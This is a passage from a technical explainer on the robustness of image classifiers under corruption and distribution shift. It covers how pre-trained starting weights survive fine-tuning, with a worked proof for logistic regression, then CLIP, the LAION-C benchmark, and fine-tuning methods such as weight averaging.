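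*Is Self-Supervised Learning More Robust Than Supervised Learning?* reached the same conclusion with different distortions. It tested ResNet-50s pre-trained on clean ImageNet images on five other datasets with changed brightness or shuffled pixels and patches. With the weights frozen, networks pre-trained with labels lost about 40% of their accuracy, while those pre-trained without labels lost 33 to 37%. The latter also lost less after full fine-tuning.

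Resistance to wrong training labels is a different property from robustness to corrupted inputs. In *Pre-Train To Gain*, Szczecina, Pellegrino and Fieguth (2025) found that when 80% of the training labels were wrong, SimCLR pre-training raised accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 test images from 27.3% to 57.2%.

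## What a pre-trained starting point can and cannot change

Pre-training followed by fine-tuning differs from training from scratch only in the starting weights, so its effect on the finished classifier depends on how much of their influence remains after fine-tuning. *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*, by Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Madry, shows that for a linear classifier the starting weights still matter only on inputs that differ from the training data in directions in which those data never vary. The paper's experiments with deep networks are consistent with this result. Pre-training improved robustness to changes that were missing from the training images, but on new photographs much like the training set, none of 55 pre-trained models had an effective robustness above 1.80 points.

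### The theorem for logistic regression

Logistic regression gives an input $x$ the score $w\cdot x$. With labels $y_i=\pm1$, it minimises

$$L(w)=\sum_i\log\big(1+e^{-y_i\,w\cdot x_i}\big).$$

Suppose that the training inputs span only part of the input space, a subspace $W$. This happens, for example, when one pixel is black in every training image. Suppose also that the loss has a minimum, which rules out data that a linear rule can separate perfectly. From any starting weights $w_0$, gradient descent with a suitable learning rate then converges to

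$$\hat w = w^* + P\,w_0 .$$

Here $w^*$ lies in $W$ and depends only on the training data, and $P\,w_0$ is the part of the starting weights at right angles to $W$.

The proof starts from the gradient,

$$\nabla L(w)=-\sum_i \frac{y_i\,x_i}{1+e^{\,y_i\,w\cdot x_i}} .$$

The gradient is a combination of training inputs, so every step lies in $W$ and the perpendicular part of the weights never changes. The gradient depends on $w$ only through the scores $w\cdot x_i$, and the perpendicular part doesn't affect these scores. The part inside $W$ therefore follows the same path whatever the perpendicular part is. The loss is strictly convex within $W$, so it has a single minimum there, and gradient descent reaches it from any starting point.

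If a linear rule can separate the classes perfectly, the part of the weights inside $W$ grows without limit. The perpendicular part still does not change, but its influence slowly fades as the scores grow.

### A leftover weight

In a simple example, each input has two coordinates. In the training data, the first is 1 or −1, and its sign matches the label 88% of the time. Its learned weight is 2, because a score of 2 corresponds to a probability of 88%. The second coordinate is always 0 in the training data, so its weight keeps its starting value $c$.

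Adding noise $\xi$ with standard deviation 1 to the second coordinate gives an input at 1 the score $2+c\,\xi$, where $c$ is the leftover weight, so its answer flips with probability $\Phi(-2/|c|)$. This probability is 25% for $c=3$ and 0.003% for $c=0.5$, although the two classifiers give identical answers on clean data. The same noise on the first coordinate flips 16% of answers, whatever the starting weights.

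A leftover weight can also be useful. Suppose the second coordinate measures how bright the background is, and haze adds 1.5 to both coordinates. An input at −1 then scores $-2+3+1.5c$. With $c=-2$, a value that pre-training on hazy pictures might produce, the two haze terms cancel.

| Leftover weight | Answers flipped by noise on the second coordinate (%) | Answers flipped by haze (%) |
|---|---|---|
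| 3 | 25 | 50 |
| 0.5 | 0.003 | 50 |
| 0 | 0 | 50 |
| −2 | 16 | 0 |

Pre-training can give the second coordinate's weight the useful value only if the pre-training data vary in that coordinate. Otherwise the weight's gradient is zero during pre-training too, and the weight stays at its random starting value. The dense digit network had a similar problem because its pre-training images had the same black margins. Label-free pre-training on ImageNet also reuses the images of the labelled task, so any new variation has to come from augmentation. This fits the earlier finding that SimCLR's robustness came largely from its augmentations.

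### How weight decay treats the leftover weight

Weight decay adds $\tfrac12\lambda\lVert w\rVert^2$ to the loss. Outside $W$ nothing opposes it, so each step with learning rate $\eta$ multiplies the leftover weights by $1-\eta\lambda$. After $T$ steps,

$$P\,w_T=(1-\eta\lambda)^T\,P\,w_0 .$$

Krogh and Hertz (1991), in *A Simple Weight Decay Can Improve Generalization*, derived the continuous version, in which the part of the weights that the training data do not constrain decays as $e^{-\lambda t}$. Even a tiny penalty therefore eventually leads to the smallest weights that fit the training data. They note that this is the best choice on average, since the training data contain no information about the unconstrained part.

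Pre-training may provide such information. In the example above, weight decay removes the harmful random weight of 3, but it also removes the weight of −2 that cancels haze.

The same weight decay setting can erase a random start but leave most of a pre-trained one, because the amount it removes depends on the length of training and the learning rate. Cohen-Wang and colleagues used a weight decay of 0.1 for both training from scratch and fine-tuning in their constructed ImageNet tests. Training from scratch took 100 epochs with a peak learning rate of 0.003, and fine-tuning took 8 epochs with a peak of at most 0.0003. Their schedules average about half the peak rate. With batches of 512 images, a weight that received no other updates would shrink almost to zero during training from scratch. During fine-tuning, it would lose about 26% of its value at the highest learning rate they tried and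 3% at a tenth of that rate.

### Penalising distance from the starting weights

Li, Grandvalet and Davoine (2018), in *Explicit Inductive Bias for Transfer Learning with Convolutional Networks*, argue that zero is the wrong reference point in fine-tuning. Their penalty, L2-SP (for "starting point"), pulls the weights towards their pre-trained values $w^0$ instead:

$$\frac{\alpha}{2}\,\lVert w_{\text{old}}-w^0\rVert^2+\frac{\beta}{2}\,\lVert w_{\text{new}}\rVert^2 .$$

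The second term is ordinary weight decay on the new last layer, which has no pre-trained values. In the two-coordinate example, L2-SP leaves the useful −2 unchanged, as would training with no penalty. Unlike training with no penalty, L2-SP also keeps the weights that the training data affect near their starting values.

One variant multiplies each squared change by an estimate of how strongly the pre-trained network's predictions depend on that weight. Others can keep individual weights, or whole filters, exactly at their pre-trained values. Li and colleagues fine-tuned ResNets, pre-trained on ImageNet or on a large set of scene photographs, to recognise objects, indoor scenes and dog breeds. All the variants gave higher accuracy on clean images than ordinary weight decay did. This supports using the penalty for fine-tuning in general, but it is little evidence of how the penalty affects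 accuracy on corrupted images.

*Rethinking the Hyperparameters for Fine-tuning* (2020) reports that ordinary weight decay usually shrank the overall size of the weights more than L2-SP did, and mostly worked best with a smaller learning rate. *Rethinking Weight Decay for Robust Fine-Tuning of Foundation Models* (2024) introduces selective projection decay, which applies the penalty on distance from the pre-trained weights only at steps that meet a certain condition.

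A distance penalty preserves harmful starting weights as well as useful ones. Cohen-Wang and colleagues cite an experiment by Salman and colleagues on a network pre-trained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on CIFAR-10. ImageNet has a tennis-ball category and CIFAR-10 does not. After fine-tuning, the network remained highly sensitive to tennis balls in images, while a network trained only on CIFAR-10 was not particularly sensitive to them.

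### Four constructed shifts of ImageNet

To test the idea on deep networks, Cohen-Wang and colleagues replace the subspace with a looser notion, the support of the training distribution. A shift is in-support if every shifted input could reasonably have come from the training distribution. For example, a change in how often cats appear indoors is in-support when the training set has cats both indoors and outdoors. A shift is out-of-support if some shifted inputs could not reasonably have come from the training distribution, as in a change from day to night when every training photograph was taken in daylight.

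If the training inputs are 1 and −1, an input of 3 lies in their span but outside their support. The training data determine a linear classifier's answer at 3, but not necessarily a deep network's.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues made two shifts of each kind by altering ImageNet. A tint mixes 25% of one colour into every pixel.

| Shift | Training images | Test images | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious tint | Half tinted in a colour tied to the category, half in a random colour | Random tint | Inside |
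| Label frequency | 500 categories rare, 500 common | Frequencies reversed | Inside |
| Unseen tint | No tint | Random tint | Outside |
| Flip | Upright | Upside down | Outside |

They trained a vision transformer from scratch for each shift and drew the trend line from its accuracies at different epochs. They then fine-tuned two pre-trained transformers of the same size in several ways. The pre-trained networks had substantial effective robustness on both out-of-support shifts and almost none on the in-support ones.

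The tint results are the most relevant to corruption, because the test images are tinted in the same way in both tint shifts. Pre-training helped when tints were new to the network, but not when the network had trained on tinted images and learned to use the colour as a clue to the category.

The boundary between the two cases is gradual. When 90% of the training images were tinted with their category's colour, pre-training did give some effective robustness. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest that randomly tinted images were so rare that the shift was close to out-of-support, and that the pre-trained networks learned more from the few examples.

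Fine-tuning very gently also produced effective robustness on the spurious tint, because the network stayed close to the pre-trained one, which had never learned to use the tint. But the gently fine-tuned networks were generally less accurate on both the original and the shifted images. The theorem describes the network at the end of training, so it does not rule out this effect in a network that stops training early.

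### The test of 55 pre-trained models

Cohen-Wang and colleagues made a wider comparison using ready-made networks. They drew the trend line from 78 networks trained from scratch on ImageNet, then measured 55 that had been pre-trained on other data and fine-tuned on ImageNet. The largest had a billion weights and was pre-trained on two billion captioned images. Some of the pre-trained networks were far above the line on ImageNet Sketch, which contains drawings of the ImageNet categories. On ImageNet-V2, a set of new photographs collected to resemble the original test set, the best was only 1.80 points above the line.

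The 1.80 points are evidence that a larger model with more pre-training data does not always lose less accuracy under a shift. They do not set a limit on how much pre-training can help against noise or fog, because ImageNet-V2 contains no added corruption.

Natural datasets usually mix both kinds of shift, so Cohen-Wang and colleagues split the images in such datasets into two groups. They trained a classifier to tell ImageNet images from shifted ones, and counted an image as out-of-support if it was more than five times as probable in the shifted dataset as in ImageNet. On ImageNet Sketch and on ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, sculptures and other renditions, pre-training gave much higher effective robustness on out-of-support images than on in-support ones. The difference remained when they weighted the images to make the two groups equally difficult. However, the in-support groups were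 small, with 162 sketches and 588 renditions.

ImageNet-V2 fits this pattern less well. The method placed 8,080 of its 10,000 photographs outside the support, yet pre-training hardly helped on either group. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest that networks fail on these photographs because the images are harder, not because they are unfamiliar. This is plausible, since a classifier can separate two collections by slight differences that are irrelevant to the object shown. But it also means that the measured split alone cannot predict where pre-training will help.

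### Which corruptions lie outside the support

Cohen-Wang and colleagues did not test ImageNet-C, but their definition can be roughly applied to it. Strong Gaussian or impulse noise and heavy frosted-glass blur are almost certainly outside the support of ImageNet, because hardly any of its photographs look like that. Slight blur, light haze, small brightness changes and ordinary JPEG compression are probably within the support. The same type of corruption can therefore be within the support at severity 1 and outside it at severity 5.

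The choice of training data affects which corruptions fall inside the training distribution's support. For example, adding Gaussian noise to the training images brings that noise inside the support but may leave salt-and-pepper noise outside. Corruptions that were not modelled in training will usually fall outside, and these are the ones pre-training might help with.

Corruption that is present in the training data can still cause errors if it is correlated with the label. If most training photographs of one category came from a noisy camera, a network could learn to treat noise as a sign of that category. Judging by the results on tints, pre-training would probably not prevent this, and the developer would have to remove the correlation from the training data.

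An experiment on CIFAR-10 combined the two problems. In 80% of the training images, the tint depended on the category. The test images had random tints and a six-pixel-wide black border absent from training. Pre-training the model and randomly tinting the training images each gave some effective robustness, and they often corrected different errors. Using both gave the highest accuracy on the test images.

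### How far the linear result carries over

The proof applies only when each weight acts directly on the input. In a two-layer network, fine-tuning can change the outputs even along directions in which the training data never vary. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) analyses a linear network that computes features $Bx$ and then a score $v\cdot Bx$. For any direction $u$ at right angles to the training inputs, fine-tuning leaves the feature $Bu$ unchanged but changes the last layer $v$, so the score $v\cdot Bu$ can still change.

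Suppose the correct rule is $2x_1+2x_2$ and pre-training has found the ideal single feature, $x_1+x_2$. The last layer starts at 0, and $x_2$ is always 0 in training. Training only the last layer raises it to 2, which recovers the rule. Fine-tuning both layers in very small steps instead raises the feature's weight on $x_1$ to 1.60 and the last layer to 1.25. Their product is 2, so the network fits the training data perfectly, but it now computes $2x_1+1.25x_2$. In this example, training the last layer first and then fine-tuning both layers avoids the problem.

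Deep networks follow this account only loosely. Kumar and colleagues measured how far fine-tuning moved the features of a ResNet-50 trained to recognise animals. The average distance was 0.0188 for images like those in the training set and 0.0167 for images of subspecies or species missing from it. The features of the unfamiliar images moved less, as predicted, but they still moved 89% as far, whereas the linear model predicts no movement in the perpendicular directions.

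Accuracy fits the theory better. For a network pre-trained on captioned web images, fine-tuning all the weights on ImageNet gave 71.5% accuracy on ImageNet-V2, compared with 69.7% for training only the last layer. On ImageNet Sketch, training only the last layer did better, with 46.4% compared with 40.5%.

ReLU networks can also keep their initial weights in directions the data don't use. In *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023) train only the first of two layers, on data confined to a subspace. The first-layer weights outside that subspace keep their random initial values, or shrink by a factor of $(1-\eta\lambda)^T$ with weight decay. Without weight decay, if half the units are active and the data occupy a small part of the input space, the output's gradient in the unused directions is roughly between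 0.5 and 1. A gradient of that size lets a small, well-chosen change to the input flip the predicted class.

They also trained all the layers of a three-layer network on digits reduced to 32 dimensions. Smaller starting weights in the first layer made the network harder to attack with changes outside the data's subspace but barely affected attacks within it. In a toy problem with a five-layer network, both smaller starting weights and weight decay moved the decision boundary away from the data in the unused direction. These tests measured resistance to attacks rather than to random noise.

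Real photographs vary at least a little in nearly every direction, so a strict subspace is an idealisation. Advani and Saxe (2017), in *High-dimensional dynamics of generalization error in neural networks*, give an approximate version for linear regression. If the training inputs have variance $v$ along one of their principal directions, the share of the starting weight that remains after time $t$ is

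$$e^{-vt/\tau},$$

where $\tau$ sets the speed of learning. By the time training has erased 99% of the start in one direction, a direction with a hundredth of the variance still keeps 95% of it.

Melamed and colleagues found that 216 of the 3,072 dimensions of CIFAR-10 images hold 95% of their variance. Independent pixel noise puts 93% of its energy into the other 2,856 dimensions, where learning is slow and the starting weights last longest. A smooth haze puts much more of its energy into directions in which photographs vary a lot, so the linear model gives less reason to expect the starting weights to have a lasting effect there.

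The training algorithm also matters. The theorem assumes gradient descent, but Cohen-Wang and colleagues fine-tuned their ImageNet networks with AdamW, which rescales the step for each weight separately. If every training input is a multiple of (2, 1), every gradient is too, but AdamW moves both weights by nearly the same amount. Its steps therefore leave the span of the training inputs and change the leftover part. Pixels that are always black, such as those in the digit margins, are an exception, because AdamW changes their first-layer weights only through weight decay.

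## Models pre-trained on web images, and corruptions they have not seen

Images collected from the web include almost every common kind of damage, so a model pre-trained on them may do well on ImageNet-C's corruptions simply because it was trained on similar ones. Li and colleagues built LAION-C to test such models on six distortions that rarely occur online. The best model classified 67.5% of the distorted images correctly, compared with 47.0% for the average person and 19.9% for a ResNet-50.

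### How CLIP learns from captions

CLIP, which OpenAI introduced in 2021, learned from 400 million images and their accompanying text from the web. One network converts an image into a list of numbers, called its representation, and a second does the same for a caption. The training loss is essentially SimCLR's, with a caption in place of the second altered copy of the image. Training therefore makes each image's representation similar to its own caption's and dissimilar to those of the other captions in the batch.

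CLIP can classify images without further training, which researchers call zero-shot classification. A developer writes a sentence for each category, such as "a photo of a frog", and the model picks the sentence whose representation is most similar to the image's. If the only categories are "frog" and "toaster", with similarities of 0.30 and 0.25, and the constant $\tau$ in the loss is 0.01, the model gives "frog" a probability of 99.3%.

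*Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) notes that most ImageNet networks lose about 12 points of accuracy on the new photographs of ImageNet-V2, while CLIP loses about 6.

Newer models change this training method. *Revisiting Model Stitching In the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes SigLIP 2 as combining image–text matching with several other tasks, including masked prediction. DINOv3 uses no text and, like the original DINO, learns by matching altered views of the same image. *Rethinking Cross-Generator Image Forgery Detection through DINOv3* (2025) argues that caption training emphasises an image's category over its fine visual detail.

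### High scores on ImageNet-C

*DINOv3* compares several large models by freezing their weights and training a linear classifier on ImageNet. Lower ImageNet-C scores are better.

| Model | Pre-training | Clean accuracy (%) | ImageNet-C score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception Encoder | Images and captions | 89.3 | 22.7 |
| SigLIP 2 | Images and captions | 89.1 | 30.0 |
| EVA-CLIP | Images and captions | 87.9 | 33.0 |
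| DINOv2 | Images only | 87.3 | 24.1 |
| Web-DINO | Images only | 85.9 | 31.2 |
| DINOv3 | Images only | 88.4 | 19.6 |

If these scores are mCEs, the usual measure, DINOv3's 19.6 corresponds to an error rate of about 15.5% on corrupted images and a robustness gap of about 4 points, compared with a gap of 37 for the ResNet-50 of 2019. If the scores are plain error rates, DINOv3's gap is 8 points. Either way, the best models are hard to tell apart on ImageNet-C.

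DINOv3 has the best score and does not use captions, so high scores on this benchmark do not require them. Like DINOv3, Web-DINO has about 7 billion weights and learns from images alone, but it scores much worse, so size and label-free training are not enough for a high score.

It is unclear why web-trained models score so highly. Li and colleagues searched LAION-400M, a public collection of about 400 million captioned web images, and easily found pictures with noise, blur, weather effects and digital damage like those in ImageNet-C. In the 2018 comparison with people, a network trained on one kind of noise did very well on that noise but failed on another kind. A web-trained model may similarly have learned each common corruption separately.

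A model can still score poorly on a corruption that was in its pre-training data. In *Prototype-Based Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (2026), a zero-shot CLIP model averages only 25.7% accuracy on ImageNet-C, probably at the highest severity. Its accuracy is 55.0% under brightness changes, 13.0% under Gaussian noise and only 33.5% under JPEG compression, even though JPEG images are very common on the web. Most web images are compressed far less heavily than the worst test images, so a model may have trained on only milder forms of a corruption. *SwordBench* (2026) similarly finds that CLIP's accuracy falls visibly from severity 3 onwards under Gaussian noise and from severity 4 under shot noise.

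### Six artificial distortions

LAION-C follows the format of ImageNet-C, with five levels of each distortion.

| Distortion | Change to the image | Level 1 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | Replaces each tile with a photograph of similar average colour | Tiles 4 pixels wide | Tiles 28 pixels wide |
| Glitched | Shifts regions sideways and separates the colour channels | 4 regions | 20 regions |
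| Vertical lines | Redraws the image as short, bent strokes | 224 columns | 60 columns |
| Geometric shapes | Covers the image with squares, circles and stars | 150 shapes | 1,000 shapes |
| Stickers | Pastes on small patches of other photographs | 100 patches | 1,200 patches |
| Luminance checkerboard | Brightens and darkens alternate squares | By 50 out of 255 | By 150 to 255 |

The images come from ImageNet's validation set. Li and colleagues grouped 285 of its categories into 16 everyday classes, such as dog, boat and chair, so that people could take the same test. They excluded images that showed objects from two classes and used 273 images per class. Applying six distortions at five levels each gives 131,040 images.

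They tested 58 vision models and two multimodal models, which accept both images and text. Only 16 of the vision models appear in every analysis. Nineteen students gave 11,400 answers and were paid a small amount for high accuracy. The students saw each image for 2.5 seconds and then had 2 seconds to choose a class. In the 2018 comparison, people saw each image for only a fifth of a second.

### Evidence that the distortions are unfamiliar

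Li and colleagues offer three kinds of evidence that LAION-C is less familiar to web-trained models than ImageNet-C. The most direct is the search of LAION-400M, which shows that ImageNet-C's corruptions occur in the collection, but not how often or how strongly. The search is weaker evidence about LAION-C, because failing to find a distortion among hundreds of millions of images does not prove its absence. People do post photo mosaics and glitch art online, although rarely.

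The second kind of evidence is difficulty. The models' scores level off near the maximum on a 16-class version of ImageNet-C but vary widely on LAION-C. However, Li and colleagues set the strongest level of each distortion so that either people or a medium-sized vision transformer could only guess. LAION-C would therefore be hard even if its distortions were familiar. Some of the distortions also remove information, such as the stickers, which hide an average of 66% of the object at level 1 and 92% at level 5.

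Li and colleagues partly answered this objection when they fine-tuned a large CLIP model on 336,000 images with the same six distortions. The table shows the model's accuracy in per cent.

| Test images | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 45.2 | 80.6 |
| Vertical lines | 51.2 | 93.6 |
| Glitched | 69.8 | 96.8 |
| Checkerboard | 88.2 | 97.8 |
| Shapes | 64.4 | 89.8 |
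| Stickers | 24.6 | 67.4 |
| Undistorted | 99.8 | 99.2 |

Most of the images therefore still contain enough information to identify the object, and much of the original loss of accuracy occurred because the model had not been trained on the distortions. The figures for shapes and stickers are less certain than the rest because they don't match the paper's separate results for each level. Li and colleagues also suspect that the fine-tuned model relies partly on cues that people would not use.

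The third kind of evidence is a distance between collections of images, the Fréchet inception distance (FID). It summarises each collection by the mean $m$ and covariance $S$ of its images' features, here taken from a CLIP model:

$$\lVert m_1-m_2\rVert^2+\mathrm{tr}\big(S_1+S_2-2(S_1S_2)^{1/2}\big).$$

The distance from LAION is about 70 for LAION-C and about 40 for ImageNet-C. This supports the claim that LAION-C looks less like typical web images, but it doesn't directly measure how familiar a model is with the distortions. If 1% of LAION-400M's images were noisy, a model trained on it would have 4 million noisy examples, yet a test set of only noisy images would still be far from the collection's average. The distance also grows with the strength of a distortion and with differences in subject matter. Finding the nearest training image to each test image would be more informative.

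Together, the three kinds of evidence make it likely that LAION-C's distortions are less familiar to web-trained models than ImageNet-C's, but they do not show that LAION-C's are entirely new to those models.

### Models and people on LAION-C

The table gives accuracies in per cent, averaged over the five levels. Guessing would give 6.25%. EVA is a vision transformer with about a billion weights. The CLIP model is the one from the fine-tuning experiment, before it was trained on the distortions.

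| Distortion | ResNet-50 | CLIP | EVA | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Average person | Best person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 28.0 | 45.2 | 48.8 | 42.8 | 34.9 | 50.8 | 58.0 |
| Vertical lines | 18.8 | 51.2 | 53.6 | 45.4 | 37.0 | 43.6 | 55.3 |
| Glitched | 20.8 | 69.8 | 70.8 | 65.1 | 46.2 | 71.0 | 78.7 |
| Checkerboard | 23.4 | 88.2 | 97.2 | 80.1 | 84.4 | 53.1 | 63.4 |
| Shapes | 21.2 | 64.4 | 81.0 | 54.2 | 60.9 | 34.3 | 40.4 |
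| Stickers | 7.0 | 24.6 | 53.4 | 36.5 | 38.1 | 29.1 | 35.7 |
| All six | 19.9 | 57.3 | 67.5 | 54.1 | 50.2 | 47.0 | 55.2 |

EVA beats the best person by 12 points overall, but its whole lead comes from the last three distortions. On the first three, the strongest model is EVA-02, a successor to EVA, which scores 53.6%, 58.2% and 78.2%. It beats the best person on vertical lines, matches them on glitched images and trails them on mosaics. At the strongest level of vertical lines, people still beat every model.

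The 55.2% figure averages the best scores of different people, because each student saw only two of the six distortions. About six people saw each distortion. Each of them classified 300 images with it, so the standard error of one person's score is nearly 3 points. Chance could therefore explain the differences between the best person and the best model on the first three distortions, but not the large differences on checkerboards, shapes and stickers.

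Li and colleagues also measured whether models and people fail on the same images. Error consistency is

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the share of images that both get right or both get wrong, and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance from their accuracies. It was at most about 0.45, where 1 would mean identical patterns of errors. When stickers cover nearly the whole object, some models probably still find the answer from scraps of background.

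Pre-training tasks may explain part of the differences between models. EVA was trained to fill in hidden parts of images, which is similar to recognising an object partly covered by stickers. BEiT-v2, also trained this way, scored 43.8% on stickers, while the three largest caption-trained models scored 20.8% to 24.6%. But BEiT-v2 scored only 11.8% on geometric shapes, so this training does not protect against every kind of obstruction.

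More web data also did not always raise the score. EVA was pre-trained on about 30 million images, and the CLIP model on 2 billion. However, EVA learned to predict a different CLIP model's features for the hidden parts of images, so it benefited indirectly from the 400 million images used to train that model. Among the medium-sized vision transformers, one pre-trained on the labelled photographs of ImageNet-21k scored 47.1%, and one pre-trained on 2 billion captioned images scored 36.4%. The second divides the image into larger patches, which may account for some of the difference.

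Models that do well on ImageNet-C still tend to cope better with distortions they have probably rarely met. Across 40 models, the rank correlation between the two benchmarks (Kendall's $\tau$) was 0.66, so about 83% of pairs of models ranked in the same order on both. Familiarity with common corruptions therefore cannot fully explain progress on ImageNet-C.

### Multimodal models in 2026

GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro date from 2024, and their makers have since replaced them several times, so their scores are weak evidence of how the best current models perform. *Latent Denoising Improves Visual Alignment in Large Multimodal Models* (2026) notes that researchers have only recently begun to test multimodal models on corruptions like those in ImageNet-C.

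*Beyond Feature Fidelity* (2026) tests a multimodal model on GQA, a set of questions about photographs, and reports no collapse in accuracy under mild to moderate corruption. As severity rose from 1 to 3, accuracy fell from 59.3% to 58.3% under Gaussian noise and from 59.3% to 55.3% under blur, but rose from 56.8% to 60.5% under overexposure. Stronger overexposure is unlikely to make questions easier, so differences of this size may be mostly chance, and even the 4-point fall is weak evidence that stronger blur lowers accuracy. Such questions are also a less sensitive test than naming an object, because a model can sometimes guess the answer from the wording.

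The paper also reports that attempting to repair the model's internal image features did not reliably help on its own. At the highest blur level, accuracy fell from 55.3% to 54.6% with repaired features alone, but rose to 56.5% when the part of the model that takes those features as input was trained as well.

### Training data or training method

Fang and colleagues tested whether CLIP's robustness comes from the number of training images, their variety, the captions, the sentences used at test time, or the contrastive loss. They measured effective robustness on natural shifts, such as new photographs, drawings and objects seen from unusual angles.

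To isolate the effect of captions, the researchers recovered the original titles, descriptions and tags of 463,622 ImageNet photographs from Flickr. They trained one model on the images with this text and another on the same images with ordinary labels. Both models fell on roughly the same trend line, far below OpenAI's CLIP. Initialising the model trained on captions with CLIP's trained text network raised its accuracy but not its effective robustness.

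In a second experiment, Fang and colleagues used SimCLR to pre-train a network on 15 million varied Flickr images without their text. They then fine-tuned it on the 11% of images whose text contained the name of exactly one ImageNet category. The network reached 35.7% accuracy on ImageNet and an average of 18.8% on the shifted test sets, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for a CLIP model trained on all the images and captions. A network can therefore get nearly all of this robustness from the same images with very little use of language.

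The evidence did not support the other explanations either. Earlier work had found that training on a random subset of a dataset lowers accuracy but leaves effective robustness unchanged, so size alone is not the cause. Contrastive training on ImageNet gave little or no effective robustness. Changing the test sentences sometimes raised effective robustness, but only by lowering accuracy, as did mixing in random guesses. Fang and colleagues conclude that the variety of the training images is the main cause, and that captions matter because they make it easy to collect varied images without labelling them.

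*Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (2023) notes that these experiments used models with low accuracy, and treats the cause of CLIP's robustness as still open. The shifts also did not include added noise or blur. The result still fits the previous section's account of pre-training, in which new variation has to come from the pre-training images or their augmentation.

A varied collection might help by teaching features that work on unfamiliar images, or simply by containing images like those in the test. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, tried to separate these two explanations using ImageNet Sketch. For each test drawing, they removed every web image that was more similar to it than the closest ImageNet training image was, which took out 8.3 million of 201 million images.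 A CLIP model trained on the rest classified 44.8% of the drawings correctly, compared with 50.2% without the removal. Models trained only on ImageNet would be expected to reach about 14% at the same clean accuracy.

But the filter left many other drawings in place. It might remove drawings of dogs that resembled a test image but leave drawings of cats, from which a model could still learn how drawings look. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, 2024) found that at least 6.4% of the images in a similarly filtered collection were drawings, paintings or other renditions. They trained a classifier to recognise such images and built a collection of 57 million images that contained almost none.

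| Training images (57 million in each case) | Accuracy on natural photographs (%) | Accuracy on renditions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Natural photographs only | 36.9 | 22.0 |
| Natural photographs, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 37.3 | 40.5 |
| Random web images | 37.6 | 40.7 |

Removing renditions from the training data nearly halved accuracy on renditions but barely changed accuracy on photographs. Much of CLIP's apparent robustness to style therefore comes from having trained on that style. On difficult or unusual photographs, however, the model trained only on natural photographs had as much effective robustness as one trained on all kinds of web images.

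Corruption may work in the same way, in which case a web-trained model's success on noisy photographs would depend largely on noisy photographs in its training data. A direct test would need a web collection without noisy, blurred or heavily compressed images. Such a collection would be harder to build than one without drawings, because mild damage is common and there is no clear line between damaged and clean images.

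### How fine-tuning erodes robustness

Developers often fine-tune a web-trained model on a narrower dataset. This usually raises accuracy on that dataset, but it can lower accuracy on shifted images. Kumar and colleagues compared full fine-tuning with training only the last layer on ten shifts. Full fine-tuning averaged 85% accuracy on images like the training data and 59% on shifted images, while training only the last layer averaged 83% and 66%.

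The new last layer, which usually starts from random weights, does much of the damage. In the linear model from the previous section, with features $Bx$ and last layer $v$, the gradient for the features is

$$\nabla_B L=-2\sum_i\big(y_i-v\cdot Bx_i\big)\,v\,x_i^\top .$$

The bracket is the error on example $i$. At first the last layer gives wrong outputs for almost every example, so these errors are large and fine-tuning changes the features a lot. As in the earlier example, the last layer then adapts to the changed features and no longer suits the features of shifted images. In this model, stopping early doesn't help, because the network never does as well on shifted data during fine-tuning as it would if only the last layer were trained.

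Kumar and colleagues' remedy is to train the last layer first, with everything else frozen, and then fine-tune the whole network. The errors were already small when the second stage began, so the features moved 10 to 100 times less than in ordinary fine-tuning. Average accuracy was about 86% on familiar images and 69% on shifted ones, which was 1 and 10 points higher than with ordinary fine-tuning. The first stage takes little computation. The advantage of protecting the features depends on their quality and on the size of the shift. Ordinary fine-tuning did better than training only the last layer when the pre-trained features were poor or the test images were very close to the training images.

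Wortsman and colleagues proposed a different remedy in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (2021). They fine-tune the model as usual, then average its weights with those from before fine-tuning:

$$\theta=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_0+\alpha\,\theta_1 .$$

Here $\theta_0$ are the original weights, $\theta_1$ are the fine-tuned ones, and $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1. If fine-tuning changed only the last layer, averaging the weights is the same as averaging the two models' outputs. Accuracy stays high along the straight line between these two sets of weights, although there is no general reason why averaged weights should work in a deep network. The method needs no extra training, and the finished model is no slower than the original.

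*The Geometry of Robustness* (2026) compares several methods on the same CLIP model, fine-tuned on ImageNet.

| Method | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Average accuracy on shifted test sets (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 63.4 | 57.4 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 74.9 | 56.6 |
| Weight averaging | 70.2 | 58.1 |
| Fine-tuning with captions (FLYP) | 72.2 | 55.3 |
| Limited distance from the original weights (TPGM) | 74.1 | 57.6 |
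| Selective projection decay | 73.7 | 57.5 |

Ordinary fine-tuning raised ImageNet accuracy by 11.5 points and lowered shifted accuracy by less than 1. The model therefore became much less robust relative to its clean accuracy, mostly because its clean accuracy rose. Weight averaging had the highest shifted accuracy, but its ImageNet accuracy was 4.7 points lower than that of ordinary fine-tuning. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025), which applies the method to language models, describes it as having no such drawback. The choice of $\alpha$ may explain the difference, since a value closer to 1 keeps more of the fine-tuned model.

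TPGM, which limits how far the weights can move, seems a better compromise in this comparison. Its accuracy on shifted images is half a point lower than with weight averaging, but its ImageNet accuracy is 3.9 points higher. Weight averaging would make fewer errors overall only if nearly nine in ten images were shifted.

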